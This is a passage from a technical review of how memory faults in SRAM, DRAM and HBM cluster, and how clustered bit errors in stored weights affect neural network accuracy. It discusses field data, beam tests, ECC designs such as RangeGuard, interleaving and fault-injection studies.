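Grouped and independent faults cause the same mean loss, and grouped faults cause a lower median loss, but a loss of four points or more is twenty times as common with grouped faults. If losses level off once a network is guessing at random, grouped faults can also cause a lower mean loss, because further errors cannot make such a network much worse. Mean accuracy could then rise even as the number of badly damaged devices increased.

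The right statistic depends on the use. The mean suits a service that spreads its work over many machines, where the total number of wrong answers matters. A manufacturer deciding which chips to sell needs to know how much accuracy varies across chips and how likely a chip is to lose more than an acceptable amount. For a safety-critical device, a low percentile of accuracy is more informative than the mean. Ma and Bloom report the median over 400 simulated fault patterns at each level of corruption, which is sensible when every pattern contains many upsets. But when fewer than half the devices have any fault, the median loss is normally zero, however severe the faults are.

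Percentiles are hard to estimate because rare events may never appear in the sample. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied accelerators that compute inside memory devices whose stored values vary slightly. Average accuracy could appear to have converged after 100,000 random simulations, yet a deliberate search found combinations of small variations that pushed the error rate close to 100%. Qin and colleagues accept that such combinations may be exceedingly rare, and recommend a percentile as a more practical target, such as the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of cases reach. Estimating that percentile still requires a large sample, because only about one of every 100 random fault patterns will fall in the worst 1%.

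For an event with a probability of one in a million, a researcher would need about three million random patterns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Injecting each type of event deliberately, measuring how often it causes an unacceptable loss, and multiplying by how often the event occurs takes far less computation. If $r_j$ is the expected number of events of type $j$ and $c_j$ is the probability that one of them causes such a loss, the expected number of damaging events is $\sum_j r_jc_j$. Researchers can measure $c_j$ in software, but $r_j$ has to come from tests on real memory and logic.

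## How faults cluster in SRAM, DRAM and stacked memory

Each circuit on a memory chip serves a fixed group of cells, so a failed circuit leaves a characteristic pattern of wrong bits. The more closely a fault model for stored weights matches these patterns and their rates, the more realistic it is.

Processors use two main kinds of memory. SRAM holds each bit in a small loop of transistors on the processor chip, and is used for caches, registers and accelerator buffers. DRAM, the usual main memory, holds each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor and is much denser. Most data-centre AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies beside the processor. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs) connect the dies.

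### From a failed circuit to a pattern of wrong bits

The cells in a memory array form a grid. Cells in the same row share a wire called a wordline, and cells in the same column share a wire called a bitline. To read a row, the chip raises the voltage on its wordline, which connects each cell in the row to its own bitline. A sense amplifier at the end of each bitline turns a faint voltage change into a clear 0 or 1. The chip then sends the bits from selected columns out through its data pins. In HBM2, the second generation of HBM, one access delivers 32 bytes over 64 pins in four transfers, called beats. Each die contains many such arrays, in groups called banks.

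The table lists the pattern that follows when each part fails.

| Failed part | Affected cells | Wrong bits in one access |
|---|---|---|
| Single cell | One | One |
| Short circuit between two cells | Two neighbours | Two |
| Bitline or sense amplifier | Part of a column | Usually one |
| Column select line | A few adjacent columns | Up to 16 |
| Sub-wordline driver | Segments of rows | 8 to 32 |
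| Row decoder | One or more whole rows | Up to all of them |
| Data pin | None, as the data go wrong in transit | Up to one per beat, always on the same pin |

The sub-wordline driver causes the most trouble for error correction. A full wordline is too long for one circuit to drive quickly, so manufacturers divide it into segments, each with its own driver. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cerberus* how one faulty driver can corrupt many bits of the same access. In DDR5, the current standard for server memory, an access takes eight bits from each of several small arrays, and adjacent arrays share a driver. A defect in that driver can therefore corrupt up to 16 bits. Ko and colleagues report that one driver in HBM3 typically serves 32 bits of each access. The driver also operates at a raised voltage, which increases the risk of wear. If it fails, all 32 bits become unreliable, and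 about half will be wrong if the values read are random.

A 32-byte access holds 16 BF16 weights, so a row fault can damage several neighbouring weights at once. A column fault usually damages one bit per access and repeats at the same position in many rows. The effect on the network also depends on the memory controller, which normally spreads consecutive addresses over many banks, so neighbouring cells on the chip may hold weights from distant parts of a layer.

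### Particle strikes

Most transient flips at ground level come from neutrons produced by cosmic rays in the atmosphere and from alpha particles emitted by traces of radioactive material in chip packaging. An alpha particle is electrically charged and leaves a trail of free charge in the silicon. A neutron has no charge, but it can hit a silicon nucleus and produce charged fragments that leave similar trails. A cell flips if its transistors collect more than a critical amount of this charge. Charge that reaches several cells can flip more than one of them, which is called a multi-cell upset.

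Smaller manufacturing processes place more cells within reach of a particle's charge trail, but they also use FinFETs, transistors shaped like thin vertical fins, which collect less charge than older planar transistors. RADNEXT's *From MOSFETs to FinFETs* compares 28-nanometre planar SRAM with 16-nanometre FinFET SRAM. A charge cloud of the same size would cover nine times as many cells in the FinFET SRAM, yet multi-cell upsets made up a smaller share of its errors. *Characterization of Single Bit and Multiple Cell Soft Error Events* reports that both single-bit and multi-cell upsets became less frequent as SRAM shrank, with a marked drop at the change to FinFETs.

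Bhuva, Tam and colleagues (2015) found the opposite for the share of multi-cell upsets. When they exposed SRAM from the same two kinds of process to heavy ions, multi-cell upsets dominated at 16 nanometres because the cells were so small. The type of particle probably explains the disagreement. Heavy ions, which are mainly a hazard in space, leave much denser trails of charge, so even a FinFET can collect enough to flip. The number of upsets then depends mostly on how closely the cells are packed.

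Supply voltage also matters because a cell at lower voltage needs less charge to flip. In 5-nanometre FinFET SRAM, multi-cell upsets account for most neutron events once the voltage is reduced. Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER* that the error rate per bit rose from 7 to 5 nanometres but fell again at 3, where it depended exponentially on voltage. The share of multi-cell upsets is therefore meaningful only when the process, particle and voltage are given. This share determined which protection looked best in Ma and Bloom's simulations.

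### Read disturbance and low voltage

Opening a DRAM row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. DRAM capacitors leak, so the chip periodically rewrites, or refreshes, every row. If a program opens one row many thousands of times between refreshes, some cells in the adjacent rows can lose or gain enough charge to flip. These errors appear in scattered columns of a few nearby rows, and their number depends on the stored data. Heavy use of a row can also disturb cells along its bitlines, which spreads errors over many rows.

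The probability of RowHammer flips also varies by location. Semiconductor Engineering's *RowHammer Vulnerability of a HBM2 DRAM Chip* describes tests in which the bit error rate differed by up to 79% between the channels of one stack. The rows at the end of each bank had significantly fewer flips than the others. An injector that uses one flip probability for the whole chip would reproduce neither difference.

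Lowering the supply voltage saves power but can also cause errors. Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 10% cut in voltage saves 19%. Manufacturers set the normal voltage above the minimum to leave a safety margin. *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* studies how far into this margin HBM can operate before bits start to flip. The cells that small manufacturing variations left weakest fail first, so the error pattern stays fixed for a given chip and voltage.

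An undervolted chip also has more transient errors because lower voltage makes circuits more vulnerable to radiation (Agiakatsikas and Papadimitriou, 2023). A realistic fault model for such a chip needs a fixed map of weak cells and a separate rate of particle strikes.

### HBM in a neutron beam

*Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct measurements of error patterns in accelerator memory. The researchers placed a data-centre GPU with HBM2 in a high-energy neutron beam, which compresses many years of natural exposure into a short test. They traced some intermittently recurring errors to cells that the intense beam had damaged, and filtered these out to avoid counting test damage as natural soft errors.

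The remaining errors had the following patterns within one 32-byte access.

| Pattern | Share of events |
|---|---|
| One bit | 73.98% |
| Several bits in one byte | 22.56% |
| Several bits on one pin | 0.19% |
| Two or three bits in other positions | 0.14% |
| More than three bits in one beat | 0.90% |
| More than three bits over several beats | 2.23% |

About 26% of events were multi-bit. At natural error rates, independent flips would almost never produce two errors in one access, so clustering explains nearly all of these events. In 87% of them, the errors fell within a single byte. Sullivan and colleagues attribute this locality to the memory's internal structure.

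Single-bit events are the most common, but they probably contribute a minority of the wrong bits, as in Ma and Bloom's simulated strikes. If each multi-bit event flipped half the bits in the region it affects, the 2.23% of events that span several beats would flip 128 bits each and contribute about 60% of all wrong bits, while single-bit events would contribute about 15%. The real proportions depend on how many bits each large event flips.

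### Error records from data centres

Beam tests measure only transient errors. According to Kim and colleagues, as DRAM shrinks, permanent and intermittent faults from process variation and wear increasingly outnumber transient errors. The evidence for those faults comes from machines in service.

*Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analyses two years of error logs from nineteen data centres, covering over 60,000 HBM2 stacks in about 15,000 accelerators. The logs recorded 466 million corrected errors, or nearly 8,000 per stack on average. But only 808 stacks (1.3%) had any corrected errors, and the errors came from 10,817 locations. Each faulty location therefore produced about 43,000 errors on average, apparently because it was repeatedly read, corrected and logged. A fault injector that converted the average error count into a uniform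 bit error rate would corrupt every stack, whereas almost all the real stacks had no corrected errors.

Wu and colleagues also classified the 1,430 banks that had errors by the pattern within each bank.

| Pattern within the bank | Share of faulty banks |
|---|---|
| One location | 50.0% |
| Two unrelated locations | 4.7% |
| Mainly one or more columns | 29.2% |
| Mainly one or more rows | 5.0% |
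| Irregular | 11.1% |

Wu and colleagues found column patterns almost six times as often as row patterns, whereas earlier studies of conventional DRAM found mainly row-related errors. They suspect faulty through-silicon vias (TSVs), but note that broken sense amplifiers could produce similar patterns. Errors were also far more frequent in the 7th, 15th, 23rd and 31st columns, perhaps because of electrical interference between wires.

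A fault at a single location can involve several bits, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that half the faults were single-bit. Among banks whose only errors were uncorrectable ones that hit running work, 47.6% had them at a single location. Ordinary ECC corrects one wrong bit, so each of these locations must have had several. Unlike a beam test, the logs can't show which bits were wrong within an access, because they identify errors by address and each address covers many bits. Address decoding can also go wrong. In one set of DDR4 field data, a software bug split errors from one column across two, which made single-bit faults look like two-bit faults.

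Uncorrectable errors cluster in time as well. In banks with more than one uncorrectable error requiring action, the next such error followed within an hour in 83.3% of cases. Corrected errors gave little warning, and a predictor based on them had a precision of only 22.2%. Row patterns were much more common, at about 33%, in banks that had both corrected errors and uncorrectable errors requiring action. This fits the structure of the array, since a row fault can corrupt many bits of one access, while a column fault usually corrupts one.

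Comparisons of field error rates between platforms need care. Ko and colleagues report 35 errors per device per month in these HBM2 dies, about 500 times the 0.07 in a fleet of DDR4 servers. They caution that the platforms and workloads differed, and that a permanent fault in faster memory can produce more errors simply because the processor reads it more often. Few stacks were faulty, so few dies also had an error rate anywhere near 35.

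Ko and colleagues also report that uncorrectable errors fell from 5,600 per billion device-hours for HBM2 to 90 for HBM3, but again warn that the measures differ. The HBM3 figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. The HBM2 figure seems to include errors found by routine memory scrubbing. If each stack in the study by Wu and colleagues had eight dies, their 52,631 uncorrectable errors amount to almost exactly 5,600 per billion device-hours. Scrubbing found 49,297 of those errors, and it can log the same fault repeatedly. The 3,334 that affected running work give a rate of about 350, so the improvement from HBM2 to HBM3 may be closer to fourfold than sixtyfold.

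On a protected GPU, an uncorrectable error usually stops the job. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles et al., 2024) reports that double-bit errors were rare but always ended the job, based on two and a half years of data from 27,756 GPUs in the supercomputer Summit. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its newer Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can limit how long a fault persists by replacing a faulty row with a spare (row remapping) or withdrawing a damaged region from use (page offlining). A simulation that leaves a row fault in place for an entire training run would therefore overstate how long the fault lasts on such a GPU, unless the fault escapes detection.

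### How interleaving changes the pattern

Suppose one SRAM row stores four 64-bit words, A, B, C and D. Without interleaving, all the bits of A come first, then all the bits of B, and so on. A particle that flips four neighbouring cells will usually put all four errors in one word, which SEC-DED cannot correct. With four-way interleaving, the row stores the first bit of each word, then the second bit of each, and so on. The same strike now puts one error in each word, and SEC-DED corrects all four. A horizontal cluster of five cells would still put two errors in one word.

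Clusters that extend vertically are less of a problem because different rows normally hold different words. The required interleaving distance therefore depends more on a cluster's width along the row than on its total number of cells. A drawback of wider interleaving is that each read must activate more columns than it needs.

Interleaving also matters in a memory without ECC. If each 64-bit word contains four BF16 weights, a four-cell strike on an uninterleaved row usually flips four adjacent bits of one weight. On the interleaved row, it usually flips the same bit position in four different weights, so one strike can flip the top exponent bit of all four. A fault injector therefore needs to model the physical order of the bits, even if its distribution of cluster sizes is correct.

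### Symbol codes

A symbol code corrects a cluster of faulty bits as one unit, whereas interleaving spreads the cluster over several words. The code divides the data into symbols of, say, eight bits and can repair a wrong symbol however many of its bits have flipped. Reed–Solomon codes, the best-known family, need two parity symbols for each symbol they can correct. Symbol codes work well when the symbol boundaries match the groups of cells that fail together.

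Stronger correction with the same number of parity bits has a price. On each read, the decoder recalculates the parity and compares it with the stored parity. The difference between them is called the syndrome, and a code with $r$ parity bits has $2^r$ possible syndromes. Each error pattern that the code can correct needs its own. If an error exceeds the design and produces an effectively random syndrome, the probability that the decoder applies a wrong correction is

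$$\Pr(\text{miscorrection}) \approx \frac{\text{number of correctable patterns}}{2^r}.$$

GPU memory typically provides 16 parity bits for each block of 256 data bits. SEC-DED uses 272 of the 65,536 possible syndromes for corrections, one for each data and parity bit, so it would miscorrect about 0.4% of large random errors. An 8-bit symbol code divides the same block into 32 data symbols and 2 parity symbols. Each of the 34 symbols can be wrong in 255 ways, which makes 8,670 correctable patterns and a miscorrection rate of about 13%. Ko and colleagues note that manufacturers often prefer SEC-DED because it detects large errors much better, and rely on restarting the job from a checkpoint when it detects one.

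Sullivan and colleagues used their beam results to design codes that avoid much of this trade-off. They compared binary and symbol-based codes and recommended two. Compared with SEC-DED, their designs reduced the risk of silent data corruption by up to five orders of magnitude and the number of uncorrectable errors by up to 7.87 times, without additional parity and with a modest increase in circuit area. The reduction in uncorrectable errors is consistent with the measured patterns. SEC-DED corrects all single-bit events but not the 26.02% of events that are multi-bit. A code that also corrects every single-byte error leaves only 3.46% of events uncorrected, 7.5 times fewer. An evaluation with independent flips would have shown almost none of this benefit, because independent flips rarely fall in the same byte.

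### Correction inside the memory chip

Recent DRAM also has on-die ECC, which corrects errors before the data leave the chip. In DDR5, eight parity bits protect every 128 data bits and can correct one wrong bit. HBM3 and HBM4 have a stronger code that repairs an aligned group of 16 bits. The processor's memory controller then applies its own ECC to the data it receives.

The two layers can interfere with each other. If two bits are wrong, a single-error code on the die may flip a third, correct bit. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that this happens to about 45% of double-bit errors, and that SEC-DED in the controller then miscorrects about 55% of the resulting triple errors. These figures imply that about a quarter of double-bit errors end as silent data corruption, although SEC-DED alone would have detected all of them. DDR5 therefore requires any miscorrection to stay within the small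 region where the original errors occurred, so that a symbol code in the controller still has only one bad symbol to repair. According to Kim and colleagues, HBM4 and the low-power memory standard LPDDR6 have no such rule.

The proposed *Cerberus* design uses one set of 32 parity bits for the link, the memory die and the controller. The die corrects only single-bit errors and must keep any miscorrection within one 16-bit symbol. The controller can then repair a whole 16-bit symbol or two separate wrong bits. The design needs a third less parity storage than HBM4.

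On-die ECC changes the mix of errors as well as their number. Ko and colleagues simulated an HBM3-style system with a 16-bit symbol code on the die and an error-detecting code in the controller. The system corrected every fault within one aligned group of 16 bits, but only 4.9% of pairs of separate single-bit errors, because the two errors usually fell in different symbols. With a symbol code, scattered flips can therefore be more dangerous than the same number of clustered flips, which is the opposite of the pattern with SEC-DED.

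A failed sub-wordline driver affects two 16-bit symbols, which is more than this code is guaranteed to correct. If each of the 32 bits is wrong with probability one half, the code can correct the fault only when one of the two symbols contains no errors, which has a probability of about $2\times2^{-16}$, or 0.003%. This matches the simulation, in which the system detected the error but could not correct it in 99.996% of cases. Most driver faults on such a GPU would therefore interrupt the computation rather than change the network's output.

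On-die ECC also has no effect on faults that arise after data pass through it, such as those in TSVs and data pins. Kim and colleagues cite field reports of a substantial number of errors in HBM3 despite its on-die ECC.

### RangeGuard

A neural network can usually tolerate a small error in a weight, so exact correction may be unnecessary. *RangeGuard*, proposed by Ko and colleagues, uses the 16 parity bits of each 256-bit block to protect the approximate size of each value. One version, for 32-bit numbers, works as follows.

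1. On a write, the memory controller assigns each of the eight numbers in the block to one of 16 ranges. Each range has a 4-bit label.
2. The controller calculates four 4-bit parity symbols from the eight labels. It stores these 16 bits with the unchanged data and discards the labels.
3. On a read, it derives the labels again from the data, which may now be corrupt, and checks them against the stored parity.
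4. The code can correct up to two wrong labels. The controller replaces each affected number with a representative value from the correct range, and passes on the other numbers unchanged.

Two wrong labels can come from two completely corrupted 32-bit numbers, so the method tolerates errors that span 64 bits. The total number of wrong bits can be higher, because flips that leave a number within its range do not change its label and use none of the code's capacity.

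An example RangeGuard table for BF16 divides values into four ranges by exponent. The lowest range covers magnitudes below 2 and has a representative value of 0.5. If the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.02 flips, the weight becomes about $7\times10^{36}$. RangeGuard restores the label of the lowest range and replaces the weight with 0.5, which is still 25 times too large but far less harmful than the corrupted value. RangeGuard does not correct a sign flip, because the exponent stays the same.

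For BF16, RangeGuard combines the labels of two neighbouring weights into one symbol, so that a 32-bit driver fault corrupts only one symbol. Ko and colleagues tested a version that corrects one symbol with finer ranges and another that corrects two with coarser ranges. In a billion simulated trials per fault type, both versions limited the damage whenever a single fault affected up to 32 bits. This result depends on alignment, because a 32-bit fault that crossed the boundary between two symbols could exceed what the one-symbol version can correct.

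Ko and colleagues used uniform random flips to measure how sensitive the unprotected networks were, but their main accuracy tests of RangeGuard used structured faults. They injected single-bit faults, adjacent pairs, 16-bit faults and 32-bit faults in proportions based on a field study of DDR5. The mix represents errors that remain after on-die correction, and only about one fault in ten affects a single bit. The 32-bit faults make up 54% of events and 79% of wrong bits. In HBM2, Sullivan and colleagues found that 74% of events were single-bit, but they counted transient errors, and HBM2 has no on-die correction.

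Without protection, the networks collapsed at about the same BER under structured faults as under uniform flips, near $10^{-8}$ for ResNet-50 and $10^{-10}$ for the two Llama models. This is probably because the two kinds of error hit top exponent bits at similar rates. A 32-bit fault covers two BF16 weights and flips each bit with probability one half, so it hits at least one top exponent bit 75% of the time. It produces 16 wrong bits on average, and 16 independent flips would be expected to hit one top exponent bit. Over the whole mix, structured faults cause about a fifth fewer damaging events at the same BER, a difference too small to notice when BER is compared in powers of ten. Results for the language models varied more between trials under structured faults, as expected when errors arrive in larger groups.

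With RangeGuard, ResNet-50 and Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to their normal accuracy up to a BER of $10^{-7}$, and Llama-3.2-1B up to $10^{-6}$. In a GPU simulation, the extra decoding reduced speed by only 0.008%. But the ranges must suit the data, and accuracy fell sharply when Ko and colleagues made them much too wide or too narrow. Some data, such as memory addresses, must be exact, so the controller can apply conventional ECC to selected regions of memory.

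## How networks respond to clustered faults in stored weights

A cluster of faulty cells harms a network only through the weights those cells hold, so two studies that simulate clusters of the same size at the same bit error rate (BER) can get very different results if they place the weights differently in memory.

### From cells to weights

Software stores a weight matrix as one long sequence of numbers. PyTorch stores a linear layer in row-major order, which keeps together the weights that feed the same neuron. A column-major layout instead keeps together the weights that multiply the same input. The hardware then assigns each bit in the sequence to a cell. Depending on the layout and this assignment, a cluster of neighbouring cells may hold several bits of one weight, the same bit of many weights, or a contiguous block of one layer.

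The example layer has four inputs, four outputs and 16 INT8 weights, stored in four memory rows of 32 cells each. Every weight is 10 (00001010 in binary) and every input is 1, so each output is 40. Each memory row holds four weights one after another, with the top bit of each on the left. In the interleaved layouts, each memory row instead starts with the top bits of all four weights, followed by their second bits, and so on. The table compares a particle strike that flips the four leftmost cells of the first memory row with a failed bitline that makes the leftmost cell of every memory row read 1.

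| Layout | After the strike | After the bitline failure |
|---|---|---|
| Row-major | One output falls to 24 | All four outputs fall to −88 |
| Column-major | One output falls to 24 | One output falls to −472 |
| Row-major, interleaved | One output falls to −472 | All four outputs fall to −88 |
| Column-major, interleaved | All four outputs fall to −88 | One output falls to −472 |

Without interleaving, the strike changes the top four bits of one weight from 0000 to 1111. In two's complement, those bits count as −128, 64, 32 and 16, so the weight falls by 16. Flipping the top bit alone would lower it by 128. With interleaving, the same strike lowers four weights by 128 each, and in the row-major layout the four errors add up in one neuron.

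Spreading the error over all the outputs can be much less harmful than concentrating it in one. If the outputs were class scores, lowering all four by the same amount would not change the predicted label, while lowering one score by 512 could easily change it. Real layers also contain negative weights, whose top bit is already 1, so the errors would differ across outputs.

### Neighbouring addresses and neighbouring cells

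Software injectors often simulate a multi-cell upset by flipping consecutive bits of a stored tensor. This is realistic only if those bits occupy physically adjacent cells. Interleaving and spreading addresses over banks often prevent that, and Ma and Bloom point out that production SRAM also scrambles addresses.

The INT8 example can show how much the assumption matters. Suppose a long memory row holds the weights feeding one neuron, every weight is 10, every input is 1, and four bits flip. The table gives the effect on the neuron's output, averaged over all possible positions of the flipped bits.

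| Which four bits flip | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Four consecutive logical bits | 4,243 | 65 |
| Four independent random bits | 11,005 | 105 |
| Four adjacent cells, with four weights interleaved | 26,331 | 162 |

If the memory is interleaved, an injector that flips consecutive logical bits understates the mean squared error by a factor of six. It makes the cluster look less harmful than independent flips, although a real cluster does more than twice as much damage as independent flips. In a column-major layout, the four interleaved weights would feed four different neurons, and the total squared error would be almost the same as for independent flips.

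The assumption has the opposite effect with ECC. Interleaving places adjacent cells in different words, so SEC-DED can correct a four-cell strike but not four flipped bits in one word. Ma and Bloom's injector flips consecutive logical bits, which they acknowledge is pessimistic for the interleaved SEC-DED memory in their comparison. The advantage they measured over ECC is therefore probably too large.

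In an unprotected memory, the damage from a fault depends mainly on how many high-order bits it can reach and whether the affected weights feed the same neuron. These two factors explain most of the differences between the published experiments.

### Several wrong bits in one weight

Clusters within a single number usually change the estimate least. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* tested adjacent flips in 16 networks, including language models, image generators and classifiers. The researchers flipped the same bit position in every value in the targeted part of the network, then counted how many low-order positions they could corrupt before quality fell below a set limit. For language models, the limit was a 1% rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The table shows this count for the most sensitive network in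 each format.

| Format | One flip | Two adjacent flips | Three adjacent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4 | at least 3 | at least 2 |
| FP16 | 6 | at least 5 | at least 4 |
| FP32 | 15 | at least 14 | at least 13 |

The safe ranges are smaller only because there are fewer ways to fit a whole cluster within the safe bit positions. Six safe positions can hold an adjacent pair of flips in five ways and a triple in four. At a fixed BER, adjacent pairs are milder than single flips because they occur half as often. In FP16, 10 of the 15 possible pairs extend beyond the safe range, compared with 10 of the 16 single flips.

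The boundary between harmless and harmful bits was also sharp. Flipping bit 11 in 1% of the targeted FP16 values in the language model Llama-3 8B raised perplexity from 6.64 to 7.01, while flipping bit 12 instead raised it to 98.6. Most of these injections were in attention scores and layer outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about stored weights, where errors also last longer.

Huang and colleagues tested double flips in weights with their fault injector, LLMFI. Without faults, the language model Phi averaged 65.54 over the 13 tasks, as calculated from the individual scores. A single flip lowered this average by 1.57 points, and a double flip in one weight lowered it by 3.62 points, or 2.3 times as much. At a fixed bit error rate (BER), double flips would occur half as often as single flips, so they would do about 15% more damage overall. This difference is small and uncertain, because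 it would disappear if the double-flip average were half a point higher.

Most of the increase arises because a random pair of flips is twice as likely as a single flip to include the top exponent bit, which by itself would double the loss. Any remaining increase could come from pairs in which both flips fall in the exponent, because their effects multiply. If one flip scales a weight by 4 and another by 16, together they scale it by 64. Huang and colleagues did not test flips that span several weights, where the layout of the memory would matter more.

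### The same bit in many weights

Faults along a memory column can do much more damage. Koppula, Orosa and colleagues (2019) provided early evidence of this in *EDEN*. They ran neural networks on DRAM with reduced voltage and shortened access times, which saves energy and time but causes bit errors. They defined four fault models to simulate these errors on other machines.

| Model | Where errors occur | What the researchers fit to the data |
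|---|---|---|
| Uniform | In weak cells scattered at random over a bank | The share of weak cells and the chance that a weak cell fails |
| Bitline | More often in some columns than in others | The same two numbers for each column |
| Wordline | More often in some rows than in others | The same two numbers for each row |
| Data-dependent | In randomly scattered weak cells, at a rate that depends on the stored bit | The share of weak cells and separate failure chances for a stored 1 and a stored 0 |

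For each memory module, the study measured real errors and fitted all four models by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed errors most probable. The uniform model fitted best for the three modules tested, which came from three major manufacturers. As a check, the study ran LeNet, a small image classifier, on the real modules and with simulated uniform errors, and the accuracies were very similar.

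This result supports the independent model, with some reservations. When two models fitted about equally well, the procedure favored the uniform one, partly because it ran 1.3 times faster in software. The uniform model can also approximate a bitline model when the columns differ little, so a good fit does not prove that columns have no effect. The errors came from weak cells that manufacturing variation had scattered over the chip, so the result does not extend to particle strikes or failed row drivers, which corrupt many cells at once.

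The data-dependent model accounts for a difference between stored 0s and 1s that the uniform model ignores. In the measurements that Koppula and colleagues used, shortened access times mostly changed 0s to 1s, while reduced voltage mostly changed 1s to 0s. Since the top exponent bit of a trained floating-point weight is nearly always 0, shortened access times should harm these weights more than reduced voltage does at the same BER.

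The researchers injected errors into ResNet101, a large image classifier, at four levels of precision. Accuracy fell at bit error rates above about 1% under every error model, but bitline errors caused the earliest and steepest fall, especially with 32-bit floating-point numbers. In their setup, the top bits of different values shared the same bitlines, so one weak bitline could corrupt many top bits. The uniform error model spread the same number of errors over all bit positions and hit far fewer top bits.

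Wordline errors were most harmful to 4-bit networks. A memory row holds eight times as many 4-bit weights as 32-bit weights, so a weak row corrupts many more neighbouring values. Koppula and colleagues found that these clustered errors significantly reduced accuracy because they compounded as they interacted in the network. This is consistent with the covariance argument for errors in weights that feed the same neuron.

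A range check can prevent much of the damage from faults in floating-point networks. Koppula and colleagues set any value outside its normal range to zero, which raised the tolerable bit error rate of eight 32-bit networks from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$. Replacing each such value with the nearest permitted one gave lower accuracy than zeroing it. The check limits the damage from a bad column but doesn't restore the weights, so if the column serves the top exponent bit, the network loses most of the affected weights.

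### Training on random flips and testing on real chips

A designer would not need an exact fault model if training on random flips also protected a network against structured errors. Stutz and colleagues tested this in 2021 with image classifiers that stored their weights as 8-bit integers. At each training step, they ran the network once normally and once with a fresh set of random flips in its weights, then used both results to update the original weights. They also clipped every weight to a narrow range during training.

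They first tested the method with random flips. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, a BER of 1% raised the test error from 4.3% to 32% in a network that used neither clipping nor training with random flips. Clipping reduced the error at this BER to 8.9%, and adding random flips during training reduced it to 7.4%.

The more demanding test used error maps from two real 14-nanometre SRAM chips at low voltage. Errors on the first chip were close to random, while those on the second ran along columns and were mostly changes from 0 to 1. The network had trained only on random bit flips, at a bit error rate of 1.5%.

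| Chip | Error pattern | BER | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close to random | 0.86% | 7.04% |
| 1 | Close to random | 2.75% | 9.37% |
| 2 | Along columns | 0.14% | 6.00% |
| 2 | Along columns | 1.08% | 9.00% |

The robustness largely carried over, but column errors did more harm than random ones. At a BER of 1.08%, the test error was 9.0% on chip 2, compared with about 7.3% on chip 1, interpolated from two results. Chip 1 would need a BER of about 2.4% to reach the same test error as chip 2. For this network, testing with random flips would therefore overstate the BER it could tolerate on chip 2 by slightly more than a factor of two. The bias toward 0-to-1 changes may explain part of the gap.

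These figures are averages over several placements of the weights in memory, and the averaging probably hides the largest effect of column errors. Shifting 8-bit weights by one cell can move a bad column from the top bit of many weights to the second bit, which halves each error. If the placements cover all eight alignments evenly, every bit position has the same error rate on average, as it does with random flips. A product with a fixed memory layout has only one alignment, so its designer would need the result for the worst placement.

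Stutz and colleagues attribute the robustness of clipped networks mainly to redundancy. A confident classifier needs large differences between its class scores, and it can produce these from small weights only by using many of them. An error in any one weight then matters less, whatever pattern the errors form. Smaller errors alone do not explain the benefit, because the INT8 scale shrinks with the weights and each flip remains just as large relative to them. To test the redundancy explanation, the researchers trained clipped networks to make less confident predictions. At a BER of 1%, one such network had a test error of 29%, compared with 13% for an otherwise similar network.

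Training on a single fixed error pattern worked much less well. A network trained on one pattern at a bit error rate (BER) of 2.5% had a test error of 7.9% with that pattern, but 14.1% when only some of the same errors were present, at a BER of 1%. It had probably learned to compensate for particular wrong values, so restoring the correct ones made it less accurate. A clipped version had a test error of 7.4% on its training pattern but 61.6% on new random patterns at the same BER.

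This may explain an apparent conflict with the earlier DRAM experiments. Koppula and colleagues found that retraining ResNet101 with a well-fitting error model raised the BER it could tolerate more than tenfold, while a poorly fitting model barely helped. Their models included the locations of weak cells, so the network could adapt to a particular memory. Fresh random flips have no fixed pattern for a network to adapt to, and clipping encourages it to spread its calculations over many weights. Training with random flips and clipping therefore seems safer for a product that must run on many different chips.

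Random flips are far from the most harmful arrangement. In a follow-up study, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) let an attacker choose which bits to flip. With up to 320 flips, the attacker could raise a classifier's test error on CIFAR-10 above 90%, no better than guessing. If the network had 5.5 million 8-bit weights, as in the first study, 320 flips would be a BER of about 0.0007%. In the first study, a BER of 1%, or about 440,000 random flips, left the unprotected network with a test error of 32%. Natural faults aren't aimed at the most important bits, so this attack shows how much the arrangement of errors can matter rather than its typical effect.

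### Bursts across a layer

Longer bursts corrupt several neighbouring weights, but this does not always change accuracy much. Khoshavi, Broyles and Bi (2020), in *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators*, injected single flips and 8-bit bursts into networks with 1-bit or 2-bit weights while they ran on a programmable chip. With up to 100 faults in the weights, accuracy changed by less than 0.6% in every test, and in many tests it improved slightly. A 1-bit weight has no high-order bit, so an 8-bit burst causes eight small errors instead of one. Even in the smallest network, 100 bursts corrupted only 0.05% of the weight bits.

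Faults in the activations had a larger effect. In one network, 100 single flips lowered accuracy by 6.5%, while 100 bursts of eight wrong bits each lowered it by 8.4%. Ten bursts, with 80 wrong bits in total, lowered it by only 0.6%. The bursts were therefore much less harmful than single flips for the same number of wrong bits, but more harmful for the same number of faults.

The power-law bursts in Ma and Bloom's simulations can be up to 256 bits long, enough to span 32 INT8 weights. But the average strike of 2.65 bits affects only 1.21 weights, because most of its bits belong to the same weight. At a fixed bit error rate, these bursts therefore damage fewer than half as many weights as isolated flips would. They are also no more likely than isolated flips to hit a top bit, and when a burst flips the top two bits of a small weight, the changes partly cancel.

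Ma and Bloom tested six small networks, each with 18,000 to 70,000 weights, that predict quantities such as house prices and the remaining life of jet engines. Their method, projection healing, repairs corrupted weights while the network is running.

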